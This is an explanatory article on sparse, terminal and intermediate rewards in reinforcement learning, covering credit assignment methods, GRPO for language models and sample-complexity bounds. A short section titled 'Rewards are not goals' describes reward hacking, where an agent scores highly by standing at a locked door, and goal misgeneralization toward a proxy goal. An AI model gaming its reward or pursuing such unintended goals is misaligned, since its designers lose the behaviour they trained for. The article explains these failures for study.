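# Terminal, sparse and intermediate rewards in reinforcement learning: credit assignment, learning speed and the goals agents acquire

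## What are sparse, terminal and intermediate rewards?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a numerical score. Code outside the agent computes this score, called the reward. Agents have learned to play board games and video games and to control robots this way, and developers train language models with the same methods. The designer of a training run must decide when the agent receives rewards. A chess program can receive one number when the game ends, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It can also receive small rewards during the game, such as one for each piece it captures. The final number measures what the designer cares about but doesn't identify which of forty moves won the game. Rewards for captures give quicker guidance, but a program can collect many of them and still lose.

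### The learning loop

At each step the agent observes the current state and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and produces a reward. One attempt at the task, from start to end, is an episode, and the number of decisions in it is the horizon, written $T$. The return adds up the episode's rewards:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} r_T$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward that follows the $t$-th decision. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 after the tenth decision adds $0.9^9$, or about 0.39, to the return. With $\gamma = 1$, the return is the plain sum of the rewards.

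The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, usually a neural network that turns a state into a probability for each action. A value function gives the expected return from a state if the agent follows a given policy from then on. Reward and value can differ sharply. For example, a chess position one move before checkmate gives no reward but has a very high value. The advantage of an action is how much better it is than the policy's average in that state. Learning typically starts from a policy that acts roughly at random, and many algorithms then adjust it, batch by batch, so that actions with a positive advantage become more likely.

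### A corridor with a key

Suppose an agent starts in cell 0 of a corridor with ten cells, numbered 0 to 9. Cell 4 contains a key, and cell 9 has a locked door. At each step the agent can move left, move right or try to pick something up. The door opens when the agent reaches cell 9 with the key, ending the episode. Otherwise the episode ends after twenty steps. The quickest solution is to move right four times, pick up the key and move right five more times, which takes ten steps.

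A designer could reward this task in at least four ways. For each, the table compares the undiscounted return of the quickest solution with that of a failure in which the agent walks straight past the key and waits at the locked door until time runs out.

| Scheme | Rewards along the quickest solution | Return, quickest solution | Return, waiting at the door without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door only: +1 when the door opens | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
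| Door plus key: also +0.5 for the first pick-up | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| −1 per step | −1 ten times | −10 | −20 |
| Distance: minus the number of cells left to the door | −8, −7, −6, −5, −5, −4, −3, −2, −1, 0 | −41 | −36 |

Door only is a terminal-only reward, given once at the end of the episode. Language model researchers call this an outcome reward. The reward for the key is an intermediate reward, meaning one given before the end for a step thought to lead to success. Intermediate rewards that a designer adds to the task's own reward to speed up learning are called shaping rewards. Scores for single steps of a language model's reasoning, or of an agent's work, are called process rewards.

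The distance scheme rewards the wrong behavior, even though it looks helpful. Stopping for the key takes one extra step at a distance of five cells, which adds a penalty of 5, and opening the door earns no reward. The agent that ignores the key therefore scores higher, with −36 against −41. A bonus for opening the door would have to be more than 5 to reverse the order, so +1 would not be enough.

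### How often, and when

How often a reward is informative is easy to confuse with when it arrives. A sparse reward is zero, or otherwise uninformative, on nearly all steps. *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Zhang, 2025) defines a dense reward as one that gives informative feedback at every step or change of state. Timing is a separate property, which describes whether the reward comes only at the end or also along the way.

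Researchers often blur the distinction between sparse and delayed rewards. For example, *DISCOVER* (2025) describes sparse-reward problems as those in which the agent sees a reward only once it has completed the task, which is a statement about timing. *MIRA* (2026) defines delay separately, as when the consequences of an action show up in the reward only several steps later. In *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) complain that the literature often confounds the two. They call rewards delayed when actions may affect the outcome all the time, but only late, and sparse when the outcome hardly varies with what the agent does, except in a few rare cases.

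A terminal-only reward is zero on every step but the last, so it is sparse across the steps of any long episode, though it need not be sparse across episodes. *Learning-Guided Sparsification of Dynamic Graphs in Robotic Exploration* (2026) measures success mainly by how much of an unknown space a robot has covered by the end, a graded score that can differ even between two failed attempts. Zhang describes a similar arrangement in the usual training of language models on human preferences, where a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer, scores a response only once it is complete. A graded reward can still be hard to learn from when it comes late. The exploration robot's designers found that the system could not learn a value function without small intermediate rewards for the knowledge gained at each step.

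The corridor example shows the other combinations. The reward for the key is rare and comes mid-episode. The −1 reward comes at every step, but until the agent first opens the door, every episode has a return of exactly −20, whatever the agent does.

Arumugam, Henderson and Bacon (2021), in *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*, turn this last observation into a general argument. Take any sparse reward and add a constant to it on every step. The reward is now never zero, and learning is no easier. They add that the best policy stays the same, which holds when all episodes have equal length. It fails in the corridor, where opening the door ends the episode and a bonus of +1 per step would pay the agent to dawdle. The main point survives, and they propose to measure something other than the number of non-zero rewards:

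$$I(A;Z \mid S) = \mathbb{E}_{s,a}\left[ D_{KL}\big( p(Z \mid s,a) \,\|\, p(Z \mid s) \big) \right]$$

$Z$ is the return from a state onwards. $p(Z \mid s)$ is the distribution of returns that the current policy gets from state $s$, and $p(Z \mid s,a)$ is the distribution once the agent has taken action $a$ there. $D_{KL}$ measures how much the two distributions differ, and the formula averages this over the states and actions that the policy visits. If the result is at most a small number $\varepsilon$ for every policy the learner might start with, the task is "information-sparse". Under the door-only scheme, a random agent in cell 2 almost always ends with a return of 0 whichever way it steps, so the two distributions are nearly the same. Under the distance scheme, a step to the right changes the return immediately. The formula measures only how much actions reveal about the return, so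 a scheme can score well even if it rewards the wrong thing, as the distance scheme does when it steers the agent past the key.

Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025), in *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*, reach a similar conclusion by counting transitions. They define reward density as the share of possible transitions that give more than the usual reward, and call a task sparse if that share is positive but far below one. The corridor has 19 states in which the agent can act (ten positions without the key, nine with it) and three actions in each, which makes 57 transitions. The door-only reward has a density of about 0.018, because only one transition earns it, and adding a reward for the key doubles the density. The −1 per step has a density of zero, because no transition gives more than the usual reward.

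They then show that a higher density of rewards doesn't always make a task easier. In a small graph with 101 transitions, three of which reach the goal, they disabled up to four of the unrewarded ones. This raised the density from 3/101 to as much as 3/97, but random exploration reached the goal less often. The change in density was tiny and they built the graph to make this point, so it is a counterexample and doesn't show that reward frequency is generally irrelevant.

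Molinghen and Lenaerts also tested the timing of rewards. A bottleneck is a set of transitions that every route to the goal must pass through. When none of these transitions earns extra reward, they call the situation zero-incentive dynamics. Picking up the key under the "door only" scheme is an example. They trained agents on a cooperative grid game in which the players must get past lasers, and rewarded the first crossing of each laser either immediately or after a delay of one to four steps. They used potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged. Over 30 training runs per setting, agents did better the shorter the delay, even though reward density was the same in every setting.

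### Finding the reward and learning from it

A terminal-only reward creates two separate problems. The first is exploration, because the agent has to reach the reward. The second is credit assignment, which means working out which of its actions led to the reward.

In the corridor, only one sequence of ten actions opens the door, and an agent that picks among three actions at random chooses it with probability $(1/3)^{10}$, or one in 59,049. An episode allows twenty decisions, so the agent can also succeed after detours, which raises its chance of opening the door to about one episode in 157. The same agent picks up the key in roughly 22 per cent of episodes. Rewarding it for picking up the key therefore produces a first reward about 34 times as often as rewarding it only for opening the door. Each further action that the direct route requires divides the chance of finding that route by three,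 so random search quickly becomes ineffective as tasks get longer.

Now suppose the agent opens the door after seventeen decisions. It wandered left twice, tried to pick up something in an empty cell, took the key in cell 4, turned back once, and went on to the end. It receives the +1 on the final move, so this one episode doesn't show that the pick-up in cell 4 was essential and the one in the empty cell was useless.

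Pignatelli and colleagues use a key-and-door task of this kind to separate exploration from credit assignment. The agent has to explore to reach a first success and then more, and it has to assign credit by estimating from those successes how much each action contributed. An agent may pick up the key by chance, in which case it will probably not do so again, or because it has learned the key's value, in which case it will. Pignatelli and colleagues also write that it is an open question how many successes a learning method needs before it starts to improve.

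Experiments support the distinction. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) reports runs of 12,000 episodes each on DeepSea, a standard test in which only one long sequence of moves leads to the reward. At depth 12, the common algorithm A2C found the reward in all 15 runs and succeeded in 89 per cent of episodes in the final part of training. At depth 14, it still found the reward in 12 of 15 runs, but its success rate in the final part of training was zero. The reason for the failure at depth 14 is less clear, because a run counts as having found the reward after a single encounter. A2C may have reached the reward often enough but failed at credit assignment, or its exploration may have reached the reward too rarely.

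*The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measured how long agents took to find the reward for the first, second and third time in DoorKey, a grid world with a key and a locked door. An agent with a bonus for varied actions first found the reward sooner than one with a bonus for surprising observations, but took longer to find it a third time.

### Rewards are not goals

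The word "terminal" has a second meaning in writing on AI safety, unrelated to the end of an episode. A terminal goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is a means to something else. "Final goal" is the safer term for the former because it avoids confusion with terminal rewards, which come last.

The conflicting terminology matters because a reward and a goal are different things. A reward function is code that produces numbers during training. A goal, if the trained agent can be said to have one, is what its behaviour tends towards across many circumstances. After training, the policy can act without the reward function. Any reward scheme therefore raises three questions, and answering one does not answer the others.

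The optimal behaviour depends only on the reward function and the environment, so one can work it out without training an agent. Under the distance scheme, the optimal behaviour is to stand at a locked door. An agent that does this is reward hacking, which means it obtains high reward in a way the designer did not intend.

With the door-only reward and any discount factor between 0 and 1, the optimal behaviour is the ten-step solution the designer had in mind. But training won't find that solution if the agent never reaches the open door by chance, however well designed the reward function is.

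A trained agent may pursue an unintended goal in new situations. Suppose an agent has learned the corridor perfectly with the door-only reward, and is then placed in a corridor where the door is already open and every cell contains a key. It picked up a key on every successful training run, so a policy that seeks doors and a policy that seeks keys and then doors would have earned the same reward. The agent may walk straight through, or it may stop at each cell to collect the key. If it competently collects keys it doesn't need, it is following a proxy goal, one that matched the intended goal in training but no longer does. This is called goal misgeneralization, and it can happen even when the reward function contains no mistake and training finds an optimal policy.

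## How is a final reward traced back to the actions that earned it?

*Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Minsky, 1961) contains the classic statement of the credit assignment problem. When a program wins at chess or checkers, Minsky asked, how can one "assign credit for the success among the multitude of decisions" behind it? He thought that dividing the credit equally, so that each of a million decisions gets a millionth, could work only where the decisions are largely independent, and that machines built this way were weak problem solvers.

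Minsky's cautionary example was a program by Friedberg that tried to write code for a very simple simulated computer. It generated random programs of 64 instructions, ran them and, after a success, made each instruction more likely to reappear in the same position. It solved some extremely simple problems, but took roughly a thousand times longer than pure chance. Minsky blamed credit assignment, because an instruction is useful only in combination with others and Friedberg's program rewarded each one separately.

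Equal credit survives in modern algorithms all the same. It does work, given enough episodes.

### Crediting the whole episode

REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, is the simplest algorithm that adjusts a policy directly. It waits until the episode is over and then updates the policy once for each decision. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, give the update as follows, here in the notation used above:

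$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \, G_t \, \nabla_\theta \ln \pi(a_t \mid s_t, \theta)$$

The policy network has weights $\theta$ and gives action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ the probability $\pi(a_t \mid s_t, \theta)$. Moving the weights in the direction of the gradient $\nabla_\theta \ln \pi$ makes that action more likely. $G_t$ is the return from the $t$-th decision onwards, and $\alpha$ is a small step size. Each action therefore becomes more likely in proportion to the return that followed it.

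With a terminal-only reward and no discounting, $G_t$ is the same for every decision. When the agent in the corridor opens the door after seventeen decisions, all seventeen get a weight of 1, including the two steps to the left and the attempt to pick something up in an empty cell. The weights are also equal with discounting, because the discounted version of the algorithm multiplies the $t$-th update by $\gamma^{t-1}$ and the return from that point is $\gamma^{T-t}$, which gives every decision a weight of $\gamma^{T-1}$.

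REINFORCE learns anyway because it averages over many episodes. The probabilities of the actions add up to 1, so making one more likely makes the others less likely. If a choice has no effect on the outcome, each option precedes success in proportion to how often the agent takes it, and the updates cancel out on average. The agent picks up the key in cell 4 in every successful episode, so the updates favoring that action accumulate. Sutton and Barto show that the expected update points in the direction that raises the expected return, but the variance of individual updates around it is a problem.

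A small calculation shows how the noise grows with the horizon. Suppose a task has $T$ yes-or-no decisions and only the first one matters: "yes" earns 1 at the end of the episode and "no" earns 0. The policy starts with even odds everywhere and has one weight per decision. Each "yes" then pushes its weight by half the return, and each "no" pushes it by minus half the return. The first weight moves by 1/4 per episode on average, before multiplying by the step size. Every other weight moves by zero on average, but with a variance of 1/8. The irrelevant weights together contribute noise with a standard deviation of

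$$\sqrt{(T-1)/8}$$

which is about 1.1 for ten decisions and 11.2 for a thousand. The useful push is still 1/4. To get the same ratio of signal to noise with a thousand decisions as with ten, the learner has to average over 111 times as many episodes.

Subtracting a baseline from the return reduces the noise. The update uses $G_t - b(s_t)$ in place of $G_t$, where the baseline $b(s_t)$ may depend on the state but not on the action. The average update stays the same because the baseline's contribution averages to zero over the policy's choice of actions. With a baseline of 1/2 in the example above, the variance of each irrelevant weight falls from 1/8 to 1/16, and the first weight moves by exactly 1/4 in every episode. The noise still grows with $T$. When Sutton and Barto tested REINFORCE on a small corridor task, the version with a baseline used a step size sixteen times larger and learned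 much faster.

### Passing value back one step at a time

Temporal-difference learning, or TD learning, doesn't wait for the end of the episode. It keeps an estimate $V(s)$ of each state's value and corrects it after every step:

$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha \big[ r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t) \big]$$

The expression in brackets is the TD error, $\delta_t$, the difference between the old estimate and a slightly better-informed one made a step later. Arthur Samuel's checkers program used a similar method earlier. At every move, it compared its direct evaluation of a position with the evaluation it reached by looking several moves ahead, and learned from the difference.

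Sutton and Barto illustrate temporal-difference (TD) learning with a drive home from work. On leaving the highway, a driver expects the rest of the trip to take 15 minutes. Ten minutes later she is stuck behind a slow truck and expects to need another 10. The trip from the highway ends up taking 23 minutes. A learner that waits until she is home finds an error of 8 minutes and, with a step size of $\alpha = 1/2$, raises the estimate for the highway exit from 15 to 19. A TD learner with the same step size updates that estimate while she is still behind the truck, comparing 15 with 10 + 10 and raising it to 17.5.

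For choosing actions, the learner needs a value for each action in each state. Q-learning, a widely used TD method, estimates these values, written $Q(s,a)$:

$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow Q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha \big[ r_t + \gamma \max_a Q(s_{t+1},a) - Q(s_t,a_t) \big]$$

In the corridor with the door-only reward, all values start at zero. Suppose the agent takes the direct route of ten steps. The first nine updates change nothing, since the reward and the next state's value are both zero. Only the last move, from cell 8 to the door, gains value. On the second success, the move from cell 7 to cell 8 also gains value, because it leads to a state that now has some. Value spreads back one action per success and reaches the first move on the tenth. With $\alpha = 1/2$ and no discounting, the first move then has a value of $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.001, when the correct value is 1.

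A learner can speed this up by storing its past steps and replaying them. Replaying a single success ten times carries value all the way to the start. TD learning can also use failures. Once cell 8 with the key has some value, an agent that reaches it and then runs out of time still learns that moving there was good, whereas REINFORCE without a baseline learns nothing from an episode with a return of 0.

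Sutton and Barto write that on tasks with randomness, TD learning has usually been faster than waiting for the outcome, though nobody had proved this mathematically when they wrote. They compared the two on a random walk through five states that pays 1 for leaving on the right and 0 for leaving on the left. Averaged over 100 runs, TD learning predicted the true values more accurately.

### Between one step and the whole episode

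The two approaches make different mistakes. A TD update relies on the current estimate of the next state's value, which may be wrong, and early in training usually is. This is bias. An update from the full return doesn't rely on estimates, but it absorbs the luck in everything that happened afterwards. This is variance. The $n$-step return is a compromise, which counts $n$ actual rewards and then uses the estimate for the rest:

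$$G_{t:t+n} = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_{t+n-1} + \gamma^n V(s_{t+n})$$

The $n$-step return is the TD target when $n = 1$ and the full return when $n$ reaches the end of the episode. The worst error of the expected $n$-step return is at most $\gamma^n$ times the worst error of the value estimates it uses. For $\gamma = 0.9$, that factor is 0.9 for one step and 0.35 for ten. A larger $n$ therefore reduces the bias but increases the variance. On a random walk with 19 states, Sutton and Barto tried values of $n$ from 1 to 512 and got the best predictions from intermediate ones.

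Eligibility traces mix all these lengths. The learner keeps a second number for each weight, called its trace. A trace rises when its weight contributes to a value estimate, then fades by a factor of $\gamma\lambda$ at every step. When a TD error occurs, each weight changes in proportion to its trace. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives one-step TD learning, and $\lambda = 1$ gives learning from full returns.

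The table shows the size of each method's update, before multiplying by the step size, after the agent's first success in the corridor. The agent takes the direct route, all values start at zero, and there is no discounting.

| Method | First move | Picking up the key | Last move | Successes until the first move gets credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One-step TD | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
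| Five-step returns | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Traces with $\lambda = 0.9$ | 0.39 | 0.59 | 1 | 1 |

Five-step returns just fail to reach the key pick-up, because exactly five moves follow it. Traces do reach it, but they assign credit by how recent an action is, regardless of its relevance. In the seventeen-decision success, the agent turned back once after taking the key, and that pointless step gets more credit than the pick-up. Traces also fade to almost nothing over long delays. With $\gamma\lambda = 0.99$, an action 999 steps before the reward gets about 0.00004 of the credit.

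### How one reward becomes many

Besides making predictions, the value function gives the policy a signal at every step. Suppose that after some training the corridor agent opens the door in 20 per cent of the episodes in which it stands in cell 4 without the key, and in 80 per cent once it has the key. If the value function predicts these success rates accurately, picking up the key produces a TD error of +0.6, although the reward at that moment is zero. Wasting a step in an empty cell might lower the chance of success from 0.20 to 0.19, for an error of −0.01. Actor–critic methods use these errors to train the policy. They replace $G_t$ in the REINFORCE update with $\delta_t$, so that each action gets credit for the change it caused in the expected return.

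These small signals come entirely from the final reward, and they add up to it. If the value estimates don't change during the episode,

$$G_t - V(s_t) = \delta_t + \gamma \delta_{t+1} + \gamma^2 \delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

REINFORCE uses the left-hand side when its baseline is the value function. The first term on the right is the step's own contribution, and the remaining terms come from what the agent and the environment did later. Actor–critic methods keep only the first term, so their updates are less noisy. *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* (Zou, Ren and colleagues, 2019) shows that shaping rewards built from a perfect value function would let an agent recognise every wrong action immediately.

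The agent, however, lacks a perfect value function. It has to learn the values from the same rare successes, and where those values are wrong, the wrong actions get credit. Minsky sketched a unit that learns which signals tend to come before reward and then issues rewards of its own, so that a machine could work through chains of subproblems without its trainer. But he warned that the values of such a system might drift to a "non-adaptive condition".

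TD learning has some protection against this, because a signal's learned value falls when the signal stops leading to reward. Sutton and Barto simulate an experiment from animal psychology in which signal B has come to predict a reward. The experimenter then presents signal A followed by B, without any reward. A gains value at first, only because of its link to B, but as the trials continue, B loses its value and A's value falls too. An intermediate reward that a designer has written into the reward function isn't corrected in this way, so the agent keeps receiving it whether or not the step leads to the final reward.

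### Comparing attempts instead of learning values

Developers who train language models face the same choice on a larger scale. A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token counts as an action. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, reports that an answer to an easy maths problem takes around 500 tokens, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 on problems from a 2025 mathematics competition. The reward comes at the end and depends only on whether the answer is correct.

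The standard algorithm for training on human preferences, PPO, uses a learned value function that gives every token its own baseline. How good those baselines are is a matter of debate. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek dropped the value function in 2024 and proposed Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, a checker scores each of them, and the algorithm computes one advantage per answer:

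$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

$G$ is the number of answers here. Every token of answer $i$ gets the advantage $A_i$.

If two answers in a group of eight are correct, and each answer scores 1 for correct and 0 for wrong, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75}$, or about 0.433. Each correct answer then gets 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. If only one of the eight is correct, it gets +2.65 and the others get −0.38, so rarer successes have more weight. The group's mean acts as a baseline that reflects how hard the question is for the current model, but it is the same at every token, so it can't show where an answer went right or wrong.

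If all eight answers have the same score, every $r_i$ equals the mean, all advantages are zero, and the group contributes no gradient. This happens most on questions that are very hard or very easy for the model. With a success rate of 1 per cent, the chance that a group of eight contains any correct answer is $1 - 0.99^8$, or about 8 per cent, so the other 92 per cent of groups contribute nothing. The developer would need groups of 69 to get at least one correct answer in half of them. A success rate of 99 per cent is equally wasteful, because nearly all groups are entirely correct. At 50 per cent, more than 99 per cent of groups of eight contain both correct and incorrect answers.

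Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *InT*, found this waste in practice. On a set of olympiad-level maths problems, more than 80 per cent of groups had no correct answer at the start of training. They also used another language model to find the first error in failed answers. In more than 60 per cent of cases, it came after the fiftieth reasoning step. When such an answer gets a negative advantage, the algorithm discourages fifty or more correct steps along with the mistake.

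On very hard problems, finding the mistake is rarely enough to reach a correct answer. Yang and colleagues tested this on 334 problems that a small model had failed to solve in 128 attempts each. Continuing from the faulty step led to a correct answer 0.07 per cent of the time, and restarting from just before it did no better. They then had the model compare its failed attempt with a reference solution and write a replacement for the faulty step. Continuing from the replacement succeeded 1.56 per cent of the time, compared with 0.17 per cent when the model wrote the replacement without the reference solution. On problems this hard, a penalty in the right place would discourage the faulty step, but the model would still have to find a better one, which is the exploration problem again.

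Giving every token equal credit is crude, but models trained this way have become much better at mathematics. Zhang's survey attributes this success partly to answer length, arguing that the approximation works for shorter answers but becomes less informative as an agent's task extends over many turns.

### Looking back from the outcome

Two proposals from 2019 try to connect an action directly with a distant reward, without passing value back through every step in between.

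*RUDDER*, by Arjona-Medina and colleagues, redistributes the return across the steps of an episode. A recurrent network, which keeps a memory of the sequence it reads, is trained to predict the episode's final return from the states and actions so far. Each step's new reward is the change in that prediction. If the predicted return jumps from 0.2 to 0.8 when the agent takes the key, the agent gets a reward of 0.6 at that step. The new rewards add up to the original return, so the best policy stays the same. In the ideal case, the expected future reward is always zero, and the agent can judge an action by its immediate reward alone. The new rewards resemble the TD errors of a good value function, but the network learns from complete episodes, so information about the door doesn't have to pass back one action at a time. The method depends on accurate predictions, and a network that has seen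 hardly any successes can't predict them.

RUDDER relies on a network with memory, but better memory does not necessarily improve credit assignment. Ni and colleagues tested this with transformers in *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (2023). Transformers are the type of network behind today's language models, and they can draw directly on any earlier part of their input. The paper distinguishes how far back an agent must remember to act well now from how long an action takes to affect the reward. A maze, for example, requires memory if a sign at the entrance shows which way to turn at the end. Transformers helped on tasks that required remembering observations from 1,500 steps earlier, but they did not improve long-range credit assignment. These results concern the agents and algorithms of that time, but the distinction still applies. A language model trained with GRPO can attend to every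 earlier token as it writes, but the update gives every token in its response the same advantage.

Hindsight credit assignment, by Harutyunyan and colleagues, starts from the outcome and reasons backwards. Given that the episode ended in success, how likely is it that the agent took action $a$ in state $s$? Call this probability $h(a \mid s, \text{success})$ and compare it with $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability before anyone knew the outcome. When the return is 1 for success and 0 for failure, Bayes' rule gives

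$$Q(s,a) = V(s) \, \frac{h(a \mid s, \text{success})}{\pi(a \mid s)}$$

Suppose the agent picks up the key in a third of its visits to cell 4, but in 90 per cent of those that end in success. The ratio is 2.7, so picking up the key makes success 2.7 times as likely as it is on average from that cell. An action that is equally common in successful visits and in all visits has a ratio of 1 and gets no credit, however close to the reward it came. The main difference from eligibility traces is that the formula doesn't depend on time. Learning $h$ is difficult because it again requires successes. And if a task is information-sparse in the sense of Arumugam, Henderson and Bacon, $h$ and $\pi$ are nearly the same for any policy the learner might start with, so the learner gains almost nothing from comparing them.

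Both methods work from records of what the agent did, but in some cases no amount of such records can reveal an action's credit. Zhang defines this credit as the difference between the expected outcome after taking the action and after taking some alternative from the same state. In his example, a hidden coin flip decides which of two actions the agent takes, and the reward is always 1. In one possible world, the first action would have succeeded whatever the coin showed, and the second only when the coin selected it. In another, the reverse is true. The records look identical in both worlds, so they can't even show which action is better. Finding out would require returning to the same state, with the same coin result, and trying the other action. Returning to an earlier state is easier for a model that has only written text than for an agent that has already changed files or sent messages.

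## How much slower is learning from a terminal reward?

Learning from a terminal reward can be almost as fast as learning from intermediate rewards, or slower by a factor that doubles with every extra decision. Much of the difference comes from how the learner explores and what it can observe before the reward arrives.

### A combination lock

Suppose an agent must open a lock with ten positions, starting at the first. At each position, one of its two actions moves it forward and the other sends it back to the start. The correct action varies from position to position. Ten correct actions in a row open the lock and earn the only reward.

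Let $E_n$ be the average number of steps an agent needs to get $n$ actions right in a row when it chooses at random. It must first get $n-1$ right and then take one more step, which fails half the time and forces it to begin again. Therefore

$$E_n = 2(E_{n-1} + 1) = 2^{n+1} - 2$$

For ten positions, that is 2,046 steps to the first reward. The agent then still has to learn from it.

We can now add a reward for each correct step and assume that a single trial shows the agent which action is right. At a position with $i$ solved positions before it, a correct first guess takes one step. A wrong one takes $i+2$ steps: one for the wrong action, $i$ to walk back and one for the correct action. The average is $(i+3)/2$, which adds up to 37.5 steps over the ten positions.

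But the missing rewards explain only part of the gap between 2,046 and 38. An agent that can see its position notices when an action sends it back to the start. If it never repeats such an action, it opens the lock within 65 steps, even though the only reward comes at the end.

| Positions | Random actions, terminal reward (average) | No repeated mistakes, terminal reward (at most) | Reward for each correct step (average) |
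|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62 | 20 | 12.5 |
| 10 | 2,046 | 65 | 37.5 |
| 20 | 2,097,150 | 230 | 125 |
| 30 | about 2.1 billion | 495 | 262.5 |

### Making untried actions attractive

In *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Koenig and Simmons (1993) showed that a simple change in how the designer represents the task or initialises the learner makes the search for a goal tractable. Early theorists had concluded that reinforcement learners without prior knowledge often need exponential time to find one. In *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, Koenig and Simmons (1996) explain that the designer can either penalise the agent for every action or change the values it starts with.

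In Q-learning, for example, this helps the agent explore. When only success is rewarded, as in the corridor with the door-only reward, values that start at zero stay there until the first success, so an agent that breaks ties at random wanders at random. With a reward of −1 per step, an action's value falls below zero once the agent has tried it, while untried actions stay at zero, so the agent prefers actions it hasn't tried. High starting values have a similar effect when the learner discounts future rewards.

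The penalty is constant, so it contains no information about where the goal is, as Arumugam, Henderson and Bacon argued. It matters here because it makes a starting value of zero optimistic. REINFORCE has no such starting values and would gain nothing from the penalty in episodes of fixed length.

Koenig and Simmons, in *Exploration with and without a Map*, study this kind of search in a deterministic world with $n$ states, each reachable from every other. Q-learning with the penalty needs at most on the order of $n^3$ steps to reach the goal. No learner that starts without knowing what its actions do can guarantee a better order of growth, because in one particular world any such learner may need $(n^3-n)/6$ steps. That is 220 steps for 11 states and 1,771 for 22. Doubling the number of states therefore multiplies the number of steps by about eight, whereas doubling the length of the lock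 multiplies the number of steps in random search by about a thousand.

A learner that builds a map can still need far fewer steps in some worlds. In one with 101 states, their formulas give a worst case of at least 62,475 steps for Q-learning and at most 3,974 for a learner that uses its map to take the shortest known route to the next untried action.

### Why theory sometimes finds no penalty for long tasks

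Jiang and Agarwal conjectured in 2018 that the number of episodes needed to learn a task must grow at least in proportion to its length, or horizon. They counted the episodes a learner needs to find a policy whose expected return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. To compare tasks of different lengths fairly, they limited the total reward per episode to 1.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2020) refuted the conjecture in *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?*. They constructed an algorithm that needs a number of episodes proportional to only a small power of the logarithm of the horizon. Their assumptions allow the whole reward to arrive on one step, so the result covers terminal-only rewards. The algorithm reuses recorded steps to simulate how other policies would have performed, and collects new episodes only when the records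 are insufficient. But it needs exponential computing time, and the number of episodes grows steeply with the number of states and actions.

Zhang, Ji and Du (2020), in *Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?*, removed most of these drawbacks. Their algorithm runs in polynomial time and gives a bonus to actions whose effects are still uncertain. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, it needs about

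$$\frac{SA}{\varepsilon^2} + \frac{S^2A}{\varepsilon}$$

episodes, up to constants and logarithms. The first term matches the minimum for a contextual bandit, a problem in which every episode consists of a single decision. For ten states, two actions and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, each term is 2,000, whether an episode lasts a hundred steps or ten thousand. The horizon appears only in the omitted logarithms, and Zhang, Ji and Du (2022), in *Horizon-Free Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, eliminated even those.

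These results are consistent with the 2,046 steps that random search takes on the lock. Random search is slow there because it keeps repeating moves whose effects it has already seen. The algorithms behind the horizon-free bounds direct the agent towards what it doesn't yet know, and the lock has only twenty combinations of position and action to learn.

The bounds also count episodes, and a longer episode contains more steps. Kearns and Singh (1998), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, counted single actions instead. They proved that the agent must take at least as many actions as the horizon is long, and that a number polynomial in the horizon, the number of states and the number of available actions is enough. The horizon-free bounds also assume that an action has the same effects whenever the agent takes it. Zhang and colleagues note that if the effects can change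 from one time step to the next, an additional factor of $\sqrt{H}$ in the learner's cumulative losses is unavoidable, where $H$ is the horizon. The number of episodes needed then grows in proportion to $H$.

The dependence on the number of states is the most serious limitation. Suppose the lock is sealed, so that a wrong action has no visible effect and the agent learns only after ten moves whether all of them were right. Its situation now depends on everything it has done so far. There are 1,023 possible histories before the final move, and each is a separate state. The formula's $S$ has become exponential in the horizon, and cleverer exploration can't help. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, prove that for every algorithm there is a deterministic task with horizon $T$ and $A$ actions on which it needs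 at least

$$T\left(\lceil A^T/2 \rceil - 1\right)$$

steps for an even chance of finding the best policy. For ten moves and two actions, that is 5,110 steps. A language model writing an answer faces a similar explosion, since every partial text is a different state. It can learn at all because its network carries over what it learned from one text to similar ones, which these bounds don't take into account.

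Credit assignment slows learning from a terminal reward further, and the length of the task alone doesn't determine by how much. In the earlier example with one relevant decision, going from ten decisions to a thousand required 111 times as many episodes, on the assumption that the irrelevant decisions were independent. Zhang points out in his survey that the noise also depends on how the updates for different actions vary together, on the baseline and on which episodes the policy produces.

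### How hints shrink the search

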